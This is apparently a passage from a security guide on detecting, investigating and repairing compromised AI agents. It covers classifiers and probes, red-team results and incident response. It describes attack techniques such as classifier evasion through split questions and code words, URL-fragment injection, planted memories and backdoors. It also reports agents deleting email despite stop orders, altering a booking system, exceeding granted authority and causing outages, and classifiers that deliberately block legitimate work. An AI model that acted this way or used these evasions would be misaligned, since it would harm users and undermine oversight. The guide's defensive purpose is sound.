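Some compromises get past every test before release, and others begin afterwards. Detecting either kind depends on what the operator records while the agent runs, and on the programs that check those records or block requests as they arrive.

### What to record

The most useful record is the full context, exactly as the software sent it to the model. Jailbreaks, injected instructions, edited system prompts and planted memories all have to pass through the context to have any effect. Poisoned weights leave no such text, though the context will still contain whatever triggered them. The operator should also record:

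- where each part of the context came from, such as the user, a particular email or a stored memory, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request from one source and an attack from another
- every tool call with its arguments and result, since "sent an email" means little without the recipient
- the versions of the model and the system prompt, using the hashes described earlier for the prompt
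- the score and verdict of every safeguard classifier, including for requests it allowed
- the person or program behind each session.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a similar minimum list: prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and identity. It omits classifier verdicts and versions, and without versions an investigator can't match a change in behaviour to an update.

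Many operators probably record much less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for how software should log its use of AI models, recommends recording the name of the tool, the number of tokens and the model that replied. It makes the system prompt, the messages and the arguments and results of tool calls optional, and advises against capturing the text of prompts and replies by default. A log with these defaults could show that an agent used its email tool at 10:14, but not what it sent or to whom.

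Full records can get very large because an agent resends its growing context at every step. If each of fifty steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent produces 50,000 tokens of new text, but a log that stores the whole context each time holds 1,275,000. The operator can store only the additions, as long as the log also shows when the software shortened or dropped earlier text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends storage-efficient logging for this reason, and warns that repetitive logs make meaningful information harder to find. The directorate wrote this guidance with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

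The guidance also advises operators not to let agents write to their own logs, and to require a person's approval before any logs are deleted. Otherwise a compromised agent with administrative tools could erase the evidence. AWS tells investigators to look for signs that someone has tampered with AI logging or removed guardrails, so an unexplained gap in the log is itself worth investigating.

### The privacy cost

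A full log of an email assistant contains a second copy of the company's mail and the employees' questions about it, so anyone who breaks into the log gets both. The Cloud Security Alliance advises keeping the logs but protecting them as archives of sensitive data.

Providers and operators often keep minimal logs by default. Microsoft points out that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users but limit what an investigator can later establish about an attack. It advises organisations to settle this conflict before an incident. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice, because it can be hard to prove what data an attacker reached without records of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources.

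For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the ordinary log. Monitoring staff can then see that a session raised an alarm without being able to read the text. Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. If an operator deletes it after 30 days, the log will no longer show the origin of a memory that an attacker planted in March and that first causes harm in June. A reasonable middle ground is to keep a record of each memory's origin for as long as the memory exists.

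### Matching known wording

The simplest detectors search prompts for signs of known attacks. The security researcher Thomas Roccia calls these signs "indicators of prompt compromise", by analogy with the malicious files and internet addresses that security teams already look for. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his four categories:

- manipulation of the prompt, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions
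- abuse of legitimate functions, such as having the model write malicious code
- suspicious patterns, such as reused templates and disguised characters
- abnormal outputs, such as a reply containing passwords or the system prompt.

Roccia's open-source tool NOVA checks prompts with three types of rules. A keyword rule looks for specific words or character patterns. A similarity rule flags a prompt if its meaning is close enough to a known example, based on a chosen threshold. The third type uses a language model to judge whether the prompt fits a written description. Keyword rules take little compute and are easy to check, but an attacker can evade them by rewording. Similarity rules catch more rewordings, though they may also flag a security trainer who is quoting an attack. Rules that use a language model are the most flexible, but the model has to process the attacker's text, which can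 include instructions meant to manipulate its judgment.

Security teams can also share indicators. Filigran's *PromptIntel* connector imports known hostile prompts into a threat intelligence platform and creates an indicator that matches each prompt's exact text. This works against people who copy a jailbreak from a forum, but changing one word avoids the match.

The security firm dogesec notes that hostile prompts often look legitimate in isolation. A request to list all customer records might be routine from an auditor but an attack from a customer. The firm therefore proposes storing the prompt as a fact and the suspected intent as a separate judgement, with a confidence level that analysts can revise as they learn more.

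These rules mainly detect jailbreaks and injections that use familiar wording. They would probably have missed the Claude Code espionage campaign, in which the attackers' requests resembled ordinary security work. If the operator also applies the rules to system prompts, instruction files and memory, they can catch planted orders. Rules about wording wouldn't flag a refund limit of £500, though. The rules also can't detect a backdoor's trigger unless someone already knows it, perhaps from a trigger scan. Rules for abnormal outputs, however, can catch a leaked password whichever route caused the leak.

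### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier learns from examples, so it can recognise attacks that don't share wording with earlier ones. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what isn't, such as help with making chemical weapons. It uses these rules to generate artificial examples of both, then trains a smaller model to tell them apart. When the main model is in use, the classifier scores the conversation and blocks the reply if the score passes a threshold.

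According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. It used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and attackers learned to exploit that separation. Some split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a file of code and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the output seemed harmless to the output classifier, which hadn't processed the question.

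*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the question while the model is still writing. Code words are much easier to recognise alongside the message that defined them.

A classifier of this kind detects forbidden content, whatever caused the model to produce it, so it could stop a poisoned model as well as a jailbroken one from explaining how to make a nerve agent. But Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither an injected instruction to forward a contract nor an edited refund limit involves those subjects. The provider's safeguards mostly cover the misuse that worries the provider, so operators need their own detectors for harm to their business. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends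 filters for prompt injection, but says that such input controls only partially reduce the risk.

### Monitors on internal activations

Providers can also use probes, like those Ye and colleagues trained, to monitor a model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing text). For each token, a probe computes

p(harmful | text so far) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues added two refinements. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't raise an alarm. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Each training label covered a whole conversation, and without this weighting the probe would have learned to treat the harmless opening of a harmful conversation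 as suspicious.

Probes take very little extra computation because the main model has already calculated the activations they use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Researchers compared a probe with two ordinary classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. They set each one to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

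Only someone who runs the model can install a probe, in practice the provider or an operator using an open-weight model. Like other classifiers, a probe can detect harm however the agent was compromised, but only the kinds of harm in its training data. Anthropic says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. This is plausible for attackers who can only send text. Someone who poisons the training data may also be able to change the activations, and in the tests on backdoored models some disguises defeated comparisons of activations.

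A probe for role confusion could in principle detect injected instructions too, but Ye and colleagues used theirs to explain attacks, not to monitor a live agent.

### The red-team test of January 2026

The production version of Anthropic's system combines both methods. A probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to an exchange classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

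Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

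| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

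The final system clearly reduces the extra computing needed, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort, although the bounty participants had found none.

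Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Nobody knows how many attacks the system missed in that month's traffic.

### Fable 5's safety margin

A provider can catch more attacks by lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a request, but this also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it knowingly blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected the larger margin to frustrate users, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

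Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, even though professional security testers write exploits every day. They should allow benign work such as debugging but sometimes block it by mistake. Most of the margin is in the fourth category, low-risk dual use, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

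The margin also gives some protection when a jailbreak works. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifiers, so with a wide margin the attacker may only get help with a task that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says this was true of the technique Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging.

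This choice made the model much less useful to people in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, describes a test in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted safeguard refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to another model on average, but the rate for biologists could be much higher.

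Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A more accurate classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful content, but it gives no figures for missed attacks before and after. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a smaller safety margin.

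A block by such a classifier isn't proof of an attack. If a team of programmers uses a model with a wide margin, most blocks may come from people fixing bugs.

### Rules and baselines for tool use

An operator can also monitor what the agent does, using rules and baselines. A rule sets a fixed limit, such as no refund over £50 without a manager's approval. A baseline describes normal behaviour, so that software can flag departures from it. If an email assistant usually sends five messages a day to people its user already knows, forty messages to strangers should raise an alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both rules and baselines, and suggests letting alarms pause the agent or automatically reduce its permissions.

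The program that applies the rules should sit between the model and its tools, and it should check the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it. EchoLeak showed that an attacker can make an agent conceal the source of its instructions. The directorate also recommends comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions, and using several independent monitors to check its reports against system logs.

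Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government agencies to monitor agents' memory for poisoning and to evaluate the error messages from failed tool calls. A burst of "permission denied" errors may mean that someone is using the agent to find out what it can access.

Because these checks look at effects, they can detect a compromise by any of the three routes. They also offer the best chance of catching an unknown backdoor when it acts. For example, a rule against running code from unapproved addresses would have stopped the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. But the checks don't reveal which route the attacker used, and they miss attacks that stay within normal limits, such as a run of undeserved £45 refunds. If the operator builds the baseline after the compromise began, the baseline will also treat the attacker's activity as normal.

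Rules for tools don't help when the text itself is harmful, as with Grok's replies about "white genocide". For these cases, Microsoft advises monitoring for unusual outputs, shifts in classifier confidence and sudden increases in user reports. An easy way to report strange replies is useful because users may notice a problem first, as Grok's did.

Strange actions don't prove an attack either. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described an assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. A tool monitor would have been right to raise an alarm, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed the actions to an agent finding an unintended way to reach its goal, with no attacker involved.

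### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 sessions in a month and attackers compromise 100 of them. A detector catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones. It therefore flags 95 real compromises and about 5,000 clean sessions (0.5% of 999,900). The share of alarms that are real is

95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

Only about one alarm in 54 is real, even though the detector classifies more than 99% of sessions correctly. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes around 850 hours.

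The operator can run a second check on the flagged sessions. Suppose it catches 90% of compromised sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it confirms about 86 of the 95 real compromises and only 50 of the 5,000 false alarms. Of the remaining alarms, 63% are real, and checking them all takes about 23 hours. But the operator now misses about 14 compromises instead of 5.

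Most of that gain disappears if the two checks make the same mistakes. For example, two text classifiers might both wrongly flag a security trainer's lesson about jailbreaks for the same reason. If the second check ran on all sessions, it would wrongly flag about 10,000, which could easily include many of the first detector's 5,000.

| Checks used | Real compromises flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
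|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Both, with independent errors | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |
| Both, if the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | about 86 | about 2,500 | 3.3% |
| Both, if the second repeats all of them | about 86 | about 5,000 | 1.7% |

In the last case, the second check makes detection worse because it removes no false alarms and discards some correct ones. Operators should therefore choose a second check that uses different evidence, such as a rule about tool calls after a classifier that examines text. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. They measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so their result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared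 false alarms. An operator can measure shared false alarms by running both checks on a sample of ordinary sessions.

The calculation is different for an altered system prompt, because one edit can affect every session. Even a poor detector may reveal the problem through a rise in the total number of alarms. If the share of flagged sessions jumps from 0.5% to 2% overnight, the operator has good reason to check for a change in the prompt before reading individual conversations.

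The 95% detection rate in this example is also optimistic. Published defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their original tests. A vendor's detection rate therefore applies to the attacks the vendor tried, and an operator should expect a lower one against a determined attacker. Operators can ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, how long they had and whether they could try again after a failure.

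An attacker who gets past a detector 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. But about 19 of those attempts would raise alarms, so an operator that groups alarms by account has a good chance of noticing the attack. Roccia also recommends tracking prompts that recur across sessions, which helps when the attacker keeps changing accounts.

### Microsoft's playbook and a hidden instruction

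In March 2026, Microsoft published a five-step playbook for detecting what it calls prompt abuse, with an invented attack as an example. A finance analyst receives an email with a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool that the company hasn't approved to summarise the article. After a # sign at the end of the link, the attacker has added an instruction to make the summary very negative. Browsers don't send that part of a link to the website, so the page looks normal, but the tool copies the whole link into the model's context. The analyst gets a slanted summary and may base a decision on it.

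The security team would work through the playbook like this:

1. **Find out which AI tools people use.** Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps detects the unapproved summariser, and Purview identifies sensitive files that the analyst's work involves.
2. **Monitor prompts.** Purview logs the tool's contact with sensitive data, while a separate event log records unusual AI behaviour. The team also makes sure that its tools remove hidden text from links before the model receives them.
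3. **Restrict access.** The team blocks unapproved tools and uses Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, to control which tools and devices can reach internal files. A misled summariser then can't open anything confidential.
4. **Investigate.** Sentinel, which collects security logs, links the AI activity to the web addresses and files involved. The team can quickly block an account or change its permissions.
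5. **Keep checking.** The team maintains a list of approved tools, searches for more links with hidden instructions and trains staff to question AI summaries.

The order makes sense, because a company can't monitor a tool it doesn't know about. But Microsoft overstates the second step when it says hidden instructions then "cannot mislead summaries". Cleaning links removes one hiding place, but an attacker could put the same instruction in the text of a web page. Microsoft also gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the playbook.

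The example is also harder to detect than the playbook suggests. The summariser sends no messages and opens no confidential files, so rules about tools and sensitive data won't flag it. The context that contained the instruction may exist only on the summariser developer's servers, and the news site never received that part of the link. The security team's best remaining evidence is probably the original email, which contains the whole link.

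## Investigating, containing and repairing a compromised agent

When an alarm or a complaint suggests that an attacker has compromised an agent, the agent may still be running with access to mail, files or money. The operator has to limit the damage before knowing the cause, without destroying the evidence that would reveal it. A workable order is to cut the agent's permissions, preserve the evidence, find out how the attacker compromised the agent, repair the weakness and test the repair.

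### What the published guidance covers

Most of this order comes from ordinary incident response. The US standards body NIST sets out the usual lifecycle in its guide SP 800-61, now in its third revision, and plans to update its incident response practices for attacks on AI. For now, the most specific guidance is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. According to RockCyber, the framework keeps NIST's lifecycle and adapts each phase. The traditional routine of isolating the machine, analysing its logs, patching it and restoring it from a backup doesn't help much if the attacker only needed to ask a chatbot certain questions.

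The framework has separate playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection and planted memories. That makes sense because each needs a different repair, but an investigator often has to start before knowing which playbook applies.

The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and their partners released guidance on agents in May 2026. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, they tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. During an investigation, this favours steps that the operator can undo, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it.

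### Cut permissions first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails without approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going and she had to run to her computer to end it. Nobody had attacked the agent. The inbox was too big for the model's context, and the rule about approval appears to have been lost when the software condensed the context.

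A reliable stop has to work outside the model, by revoking the agent's credentials or disabling its tools, because a message telling the agent to stop is only more text in its context. The operator should test the stop before an emergency.

The operator should first remove permissions that let the agent change something or send data out, such as paying, deleting, emailing, running code and writing to memory. The operator should also pause scheduled tasks and any other agents that use the same credentials. Freezing the session, if the software allows it, is better than shutting it down, because some of the context may exist only in the running program. But if data is leaking and freezing isn't possible, the operator should shut the agent down and accept the loss of evidence.

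### Copy the evidence before changing anything

Restoring a prompt or clearing a memory can destroy the only copy of the attacker's text. Before doing either, the investigator should copy the logs, the current system prompt, the memory and any document index the agent searches. Some records may exist only at the provider, which may delete them on a schedule, so the operator should promptly ask the provider to keep them.

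The agent's own explanation is not good evidence. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her rule, it said yes, and that it had violated the rule. If the rule had dropped out of the context, OpenClaw most likely based that answer on her question, which repeated the rule.

### Change one thing at a time

To find the cause of an agent's misbehaviour, an investigator can run a copy of the agent, cut off from real systems and connected to dummy tools, and see which change makes the misbehaviour stop. Investigators can't determine the cause by inspecting the model's weights. AISI Japan's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) lists this opacity among the inherent characteristics of AI.

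The first runs should reproduce the problem with everything set up as it was during the incident. The investigator then changes one part, runs the agent again many times, and restores the original before changing the next part.

| What the investigator changes | If the misbehaviour stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a fresh session with the same request | Something in the old conversation probably caused it, such as a jailbreak, an injection or a lost instruction | The cause lasts between sessions, or is in the request itself |
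| Restores the approved system prompt | Someone changed the prompt, with or without permission | The cause is elsewhere, or the approved prompt has the same fault |
| Empties the memory | A stored note caused it, either planted or simply wrong | The cause is elsewhere |
| Replaces retrieved documents with clean ones | A document contained an injection or an error | The cause is elsewhere |
| Uses another model version | The first version may be poisoned or faulty, or the attacker's text may work less well on the second | Text or code is the likelier cause, though both versions may share the same poison |
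| Uses the previous release of the agent's software | The update probably introduced a bug | A recent bug is less likely |

Results from another model version are the easiest to misread. FAR.AI found that biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5, so an ordinary jailbreak can stop working when the model changes, making it look as if the original model was poisoned. Poisoned weights become a much better explanation if the original version still misbehaves with an approved prompt, an empty memory and no suspicious text in the request.

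Take the shop whose agent may refund up to £50, and suppose that it has paid a customer £480. The hash of the prompt matches. The investigator replays the customer's request 100 times under each condition and gets these results:

| Condition | Excessive refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything as found | 30 |
| Fresh session | 28 |
| Approved prompt | 31 |
| Empty memory | 0 |
| Another model version | 22 |

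The investigator removes notes from the agent's memory one at a time and finds one saying that this customer is entitled to larger refunds. If the customer planted it, this is a compromise. If a manager saved it after approving a single exception, the agent has misapplied a genuine note, and the shop has a bug. The runs would look identical in both cases, so the investigator needs the record of who wrote the note.

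Misbehaviour can also have more than one cause. If several changes each stop it, it may depend on all the changed parts together, for example a planted note and a prompt that tells the agent to obey its notes. If no single change stops it, there may be two causes, each enough to produce it alone. The investigator can check this by starting with everything clean and adding the suspect parts back one by one.

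### Why one clean rerun proves little

A compromised agent may misbehave only occasionally. If it does so in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the problem at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, a single rerun will look normal 95% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes nearly 3,000 runs.

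An investigator who initially puts the chance that the agent is compromised in this way at 50% should lower it only to about 49% after one normal run, and to about 5% after 59 normal runs.

Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 3 of 60 runs with the current prompt and in none of 60 with the approved one. This difference could be chance, because if the prompt had no effect, all three bad runs would still fall in the first group about 12% of the time. With 6 bad runs in 120 against none in 120, that probability drops to 1.5%.

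More runs don't help if they leave out the conditions that caused the problem. Yue's agent had worked properly for weeks on a small test inbox and presumably would have continued to.

Backdoors are the extreme case. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples that lacked the trigger. Even at that maximum rate, an investigator would need about 5,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the command, and another backdoor might never appear without its trigger.

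Replaying the whole recorded context is better than retyping the request, because if a trigger set off the behaviour, it should be somewhere in that record. The investigator can then cut the context down piece by piece to find the smallest part that still causes the behaviour. A short phrase that causes the same odd action in unrelated conversations, but only on one model, suggests a backdoor, though some ordinary jailbreaks also do this.

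### Bugs and misbehaviour without an attacker

Attacks may be a small minority of AI failures. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. This figure is a poor estimate for an agent in 2026, because the incidents predate today's agents and came from news reports, which attackers try to stay out of. It is still a reason to seriously consider explanations other than an attack.

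In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon tested agents in thousands of runs. According to SmarterArticles, the agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of them. If overstepping is anywhere near that common in ordinary use, an operator who sees an agent exceed its instructions has reason to investigate but hardly any evidence of an attack.

People sometimes disagree about whether the agent was at fault. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that changes by Amazon's coding agent Kiro had triggered outages, including one of about 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes with minimal oversight. Amazon, as quoted by Docker, blamed "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls". Neither account involves an attacker, and the two are mostly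 compatible, since excessive access could have allowed the agent to make a damaging change.

A bug often starts with a software release and affects many users, as xAI said happened with Grok in July 2025. Misbehaviour by the model itself is harder to recognise. It tends to continue even when the agent runs with an approved prompt, clean documents and an empty memory, and it often helps the agent complete its assigned task, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A backdoor can also persist under those conditions, but its effect usually serves someone else's purpose.

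### Match the repair to the route

| Cause | Repair | What could bring the problem back |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by the user | End the session and, if necessary, suspend the account | The user repeats the jailbreak in a new session |
| Instructions in an email, page or file | End the session and quarantine the source | The agent reads another copy |
| Altered system prompt | Restore the approved prompt and end every session that used the altered one | The intruder can still edit the prompt |
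| Planted memory | Remove the note and any later notes based on it | The original source plants it again |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Retrain from a clean checkpoint without the bad examples | The same supplier sends more |
| Poisoned model from a provider | Switch to a model that doesn't share the poison | The operator picks another model built on the same one |

An operator can repair a compromised agent's memory by emptying the whole store or by restoring a copy from before the attack. Emptying it is safest when nobody can tell which notes the attacker planted, but users lose everything useful the agent had saved for them. Restoring a copy keeps most of that, but the operator has to know when the attack began.

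Replacing a poisoned model is better than training it a little more on good behaviour, because attempts to remove backdoors have had mixed results. The new model may handle ordinary requests differently, though, so the operator has to test those again.

The operator should start by revoking every password and key the agent could have read, even if the logs show no misuse, because an attacker may have copied them to use elsewhere. It should issue new ones to the agent only after closing the route the attacker used, since the agent may otherwise reveal those too.

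Someone must also review what the agent has done since the earliest date the compromise could have begun. The shop can reclaim a refund or reverse a change to a customer's account, but it can't recall data the agent has sent to a stranger. The reviewer should look especially for changes that would let the attacker back in, such as new accounts, mail-forwarding rules, scheduled tasks and edits to instruction files. If the agent writes software, its recent code needs review too.

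### Test before restoring access

After the repair, the investigator repeats the runs that showed the problem and adds some ordinary work to check that the agent can still do its job. Fifty-nine clean runs rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, but a rate just below 5% could still mean nearly 500 bad sessions in a month of 10,000 sessions. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or 10 bad sessions a month.

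No practical number of tests can rule out rare failures, so the operator should restore access gradually. The agent might first regain permission to read, then to make reversible changes, and only later to send money or delete files.

### The AgentCore flaws

On 8 October 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity published details of a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies run AI agents. Anyone who could chat with one publicly accessible agent could get it to give away temporary credentials. The damage then depended on the agent's role, which is the set of permissions attached to those credentials (Cornelißen, *AgentCorruption*, 2026).

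The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and region. The researchers could use one public agent's credentials to download other agents' source code, read private conversations, call internal agents and retrieve stored keys for outside services. If the operator had given the public agent a narrow role of its own, the damage would have been limited to that agent.

The researchers could also write to other agents' long-term memory, where they planted notes that gave an attacker lasting control of those agents. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the notes remained. An operator who only replaced the credentials would have left the agents compromised while their users continued to trust them.

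Zenity reported the exposed credentials to Amazon on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February, Amazon made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents, and in April it closed the credentials report as "informative". The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June, but by 29 September Amazon had removed the role's permissions to call other agents, read their private conversations and retrieve secrets from Amazon's central store. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the flaws by real attackers.

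Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson said the research described "expected and documented behavior". Amazon has a point, because customers could always write narrower roles. After a separate report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, Amazon's documentation also warned that the default roles were "designed for development and testing purposes". But people in a hurry keep defaults, and a warning doesn't change the permissions those defaults grant. Amazon's later decision to cut the permissions suggests the old default was broader than it needed to be.

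### Permissions, isolation and human approval

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even when an attacker fully controls its output. A second AgentCore flaw shows this on a smaller scale. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user could bypass the model and its safeguards to run an agent's tools, but only the tools the operator had set up for that agent.

Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less flexible. An email assistant that can only draft replies can't obey an order to forward the company's contracts, but the employee has to press "send" every time. Someone also has to write and maintain a separate role for each agent, and mistakes are easy to make. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* describes Greenlight, a system Amazon now uses to apply automated reasoning to agents' access controls. Such a check can find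 unintended access, but it can't prevent misuse of access that the agent needs.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, usually by running it in a separate virtual machine with little or no network access. This is useful for agents that run code, but an agent without web access can't do online research. Isolation can also fail. Each AgentCore agent already had its own virtual machine when Zenity obtained credentials that worked outside it. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* describes another case, in which the security company BeyondTrust got data out of AgentCore's sandbox for running code. How much data it could take depended on the role's permissions, so isolated agents still need restricted permissions.

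Fixed technical limits reliably stop some attacks. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* gives the examples of blocking image links in Microsoft Copilot and checking links in ChatGPT. Companies give up some of this protection to keep products useful, and Zenity says that vendors often relax the limits under competitive pressure.

With human approval, the agent keeps broad abilities but has to wait for a person before using them. This only works if the person pays attention, and Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that reviewers soon lose concentration, according to The Next Web's article on human oversight of AI. If an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, the reviewer needs 100 minutes a day to approve them all, and almost all are harmless. If only ten of those calls are hard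 to undo, approving just those takes two and a half minutes, and the reviewer is more likely to read them.

For most agents, it seems best to set narrow permissions first, then isolate anything that runs code or reads text from strangers, and require human approval only for rare, irreversible actions. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, amount or file from the tool call, because a compromised agent can describe a harmful action as harmless.

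## Classifying the compromise in security terms

After repairing an agent, an operator usually has to describe the incident to people who never saw it, such as its security team, the provider or an insurer. Security specialists have standard terms for what an attack damaged, how it progressed and which flaw allowed it. Most of these terms are older than language models, so some fit agents awkwardly.

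### What the attack damaged

Security specialists traditionally ask which of three properties an attack broke. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, integrity means only authorised people can change it, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

Agents need a fourth security property, which is that they stay within the limits of their delegated authority. An operator gives an agent powers for particular purposes, and an attacker can turn those powers to other ends without getting past any access control. In November 2024, for example, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to pay out $47,000. Freysa already had the technical ability to make the payment, so the attacker only had to overcome its instructions about when to do so.

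NIST sorts attackers' aims in much the same way in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its categories are availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and, for generative AI, "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how people may use the system.

An incident report should record the route separately from the damage, because each route can lead to several kinds of damage.

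| Route | What the route itself breaks | What the agent may then damage |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The limits that the provider or operator set | Confidentiality of other organisations' data, as in the Claude Code espionage campaign |
| Altered system prompt | Integrity of the operator's instructions | Integrity of the replies, as with Grok, or of the accounts, as with a £500 refund limit |
| Poisoned training data | Integrity of the model | Availability, if a trigger makes the model write gibberish; almost anything, if it makes an agent run an attacker's code |

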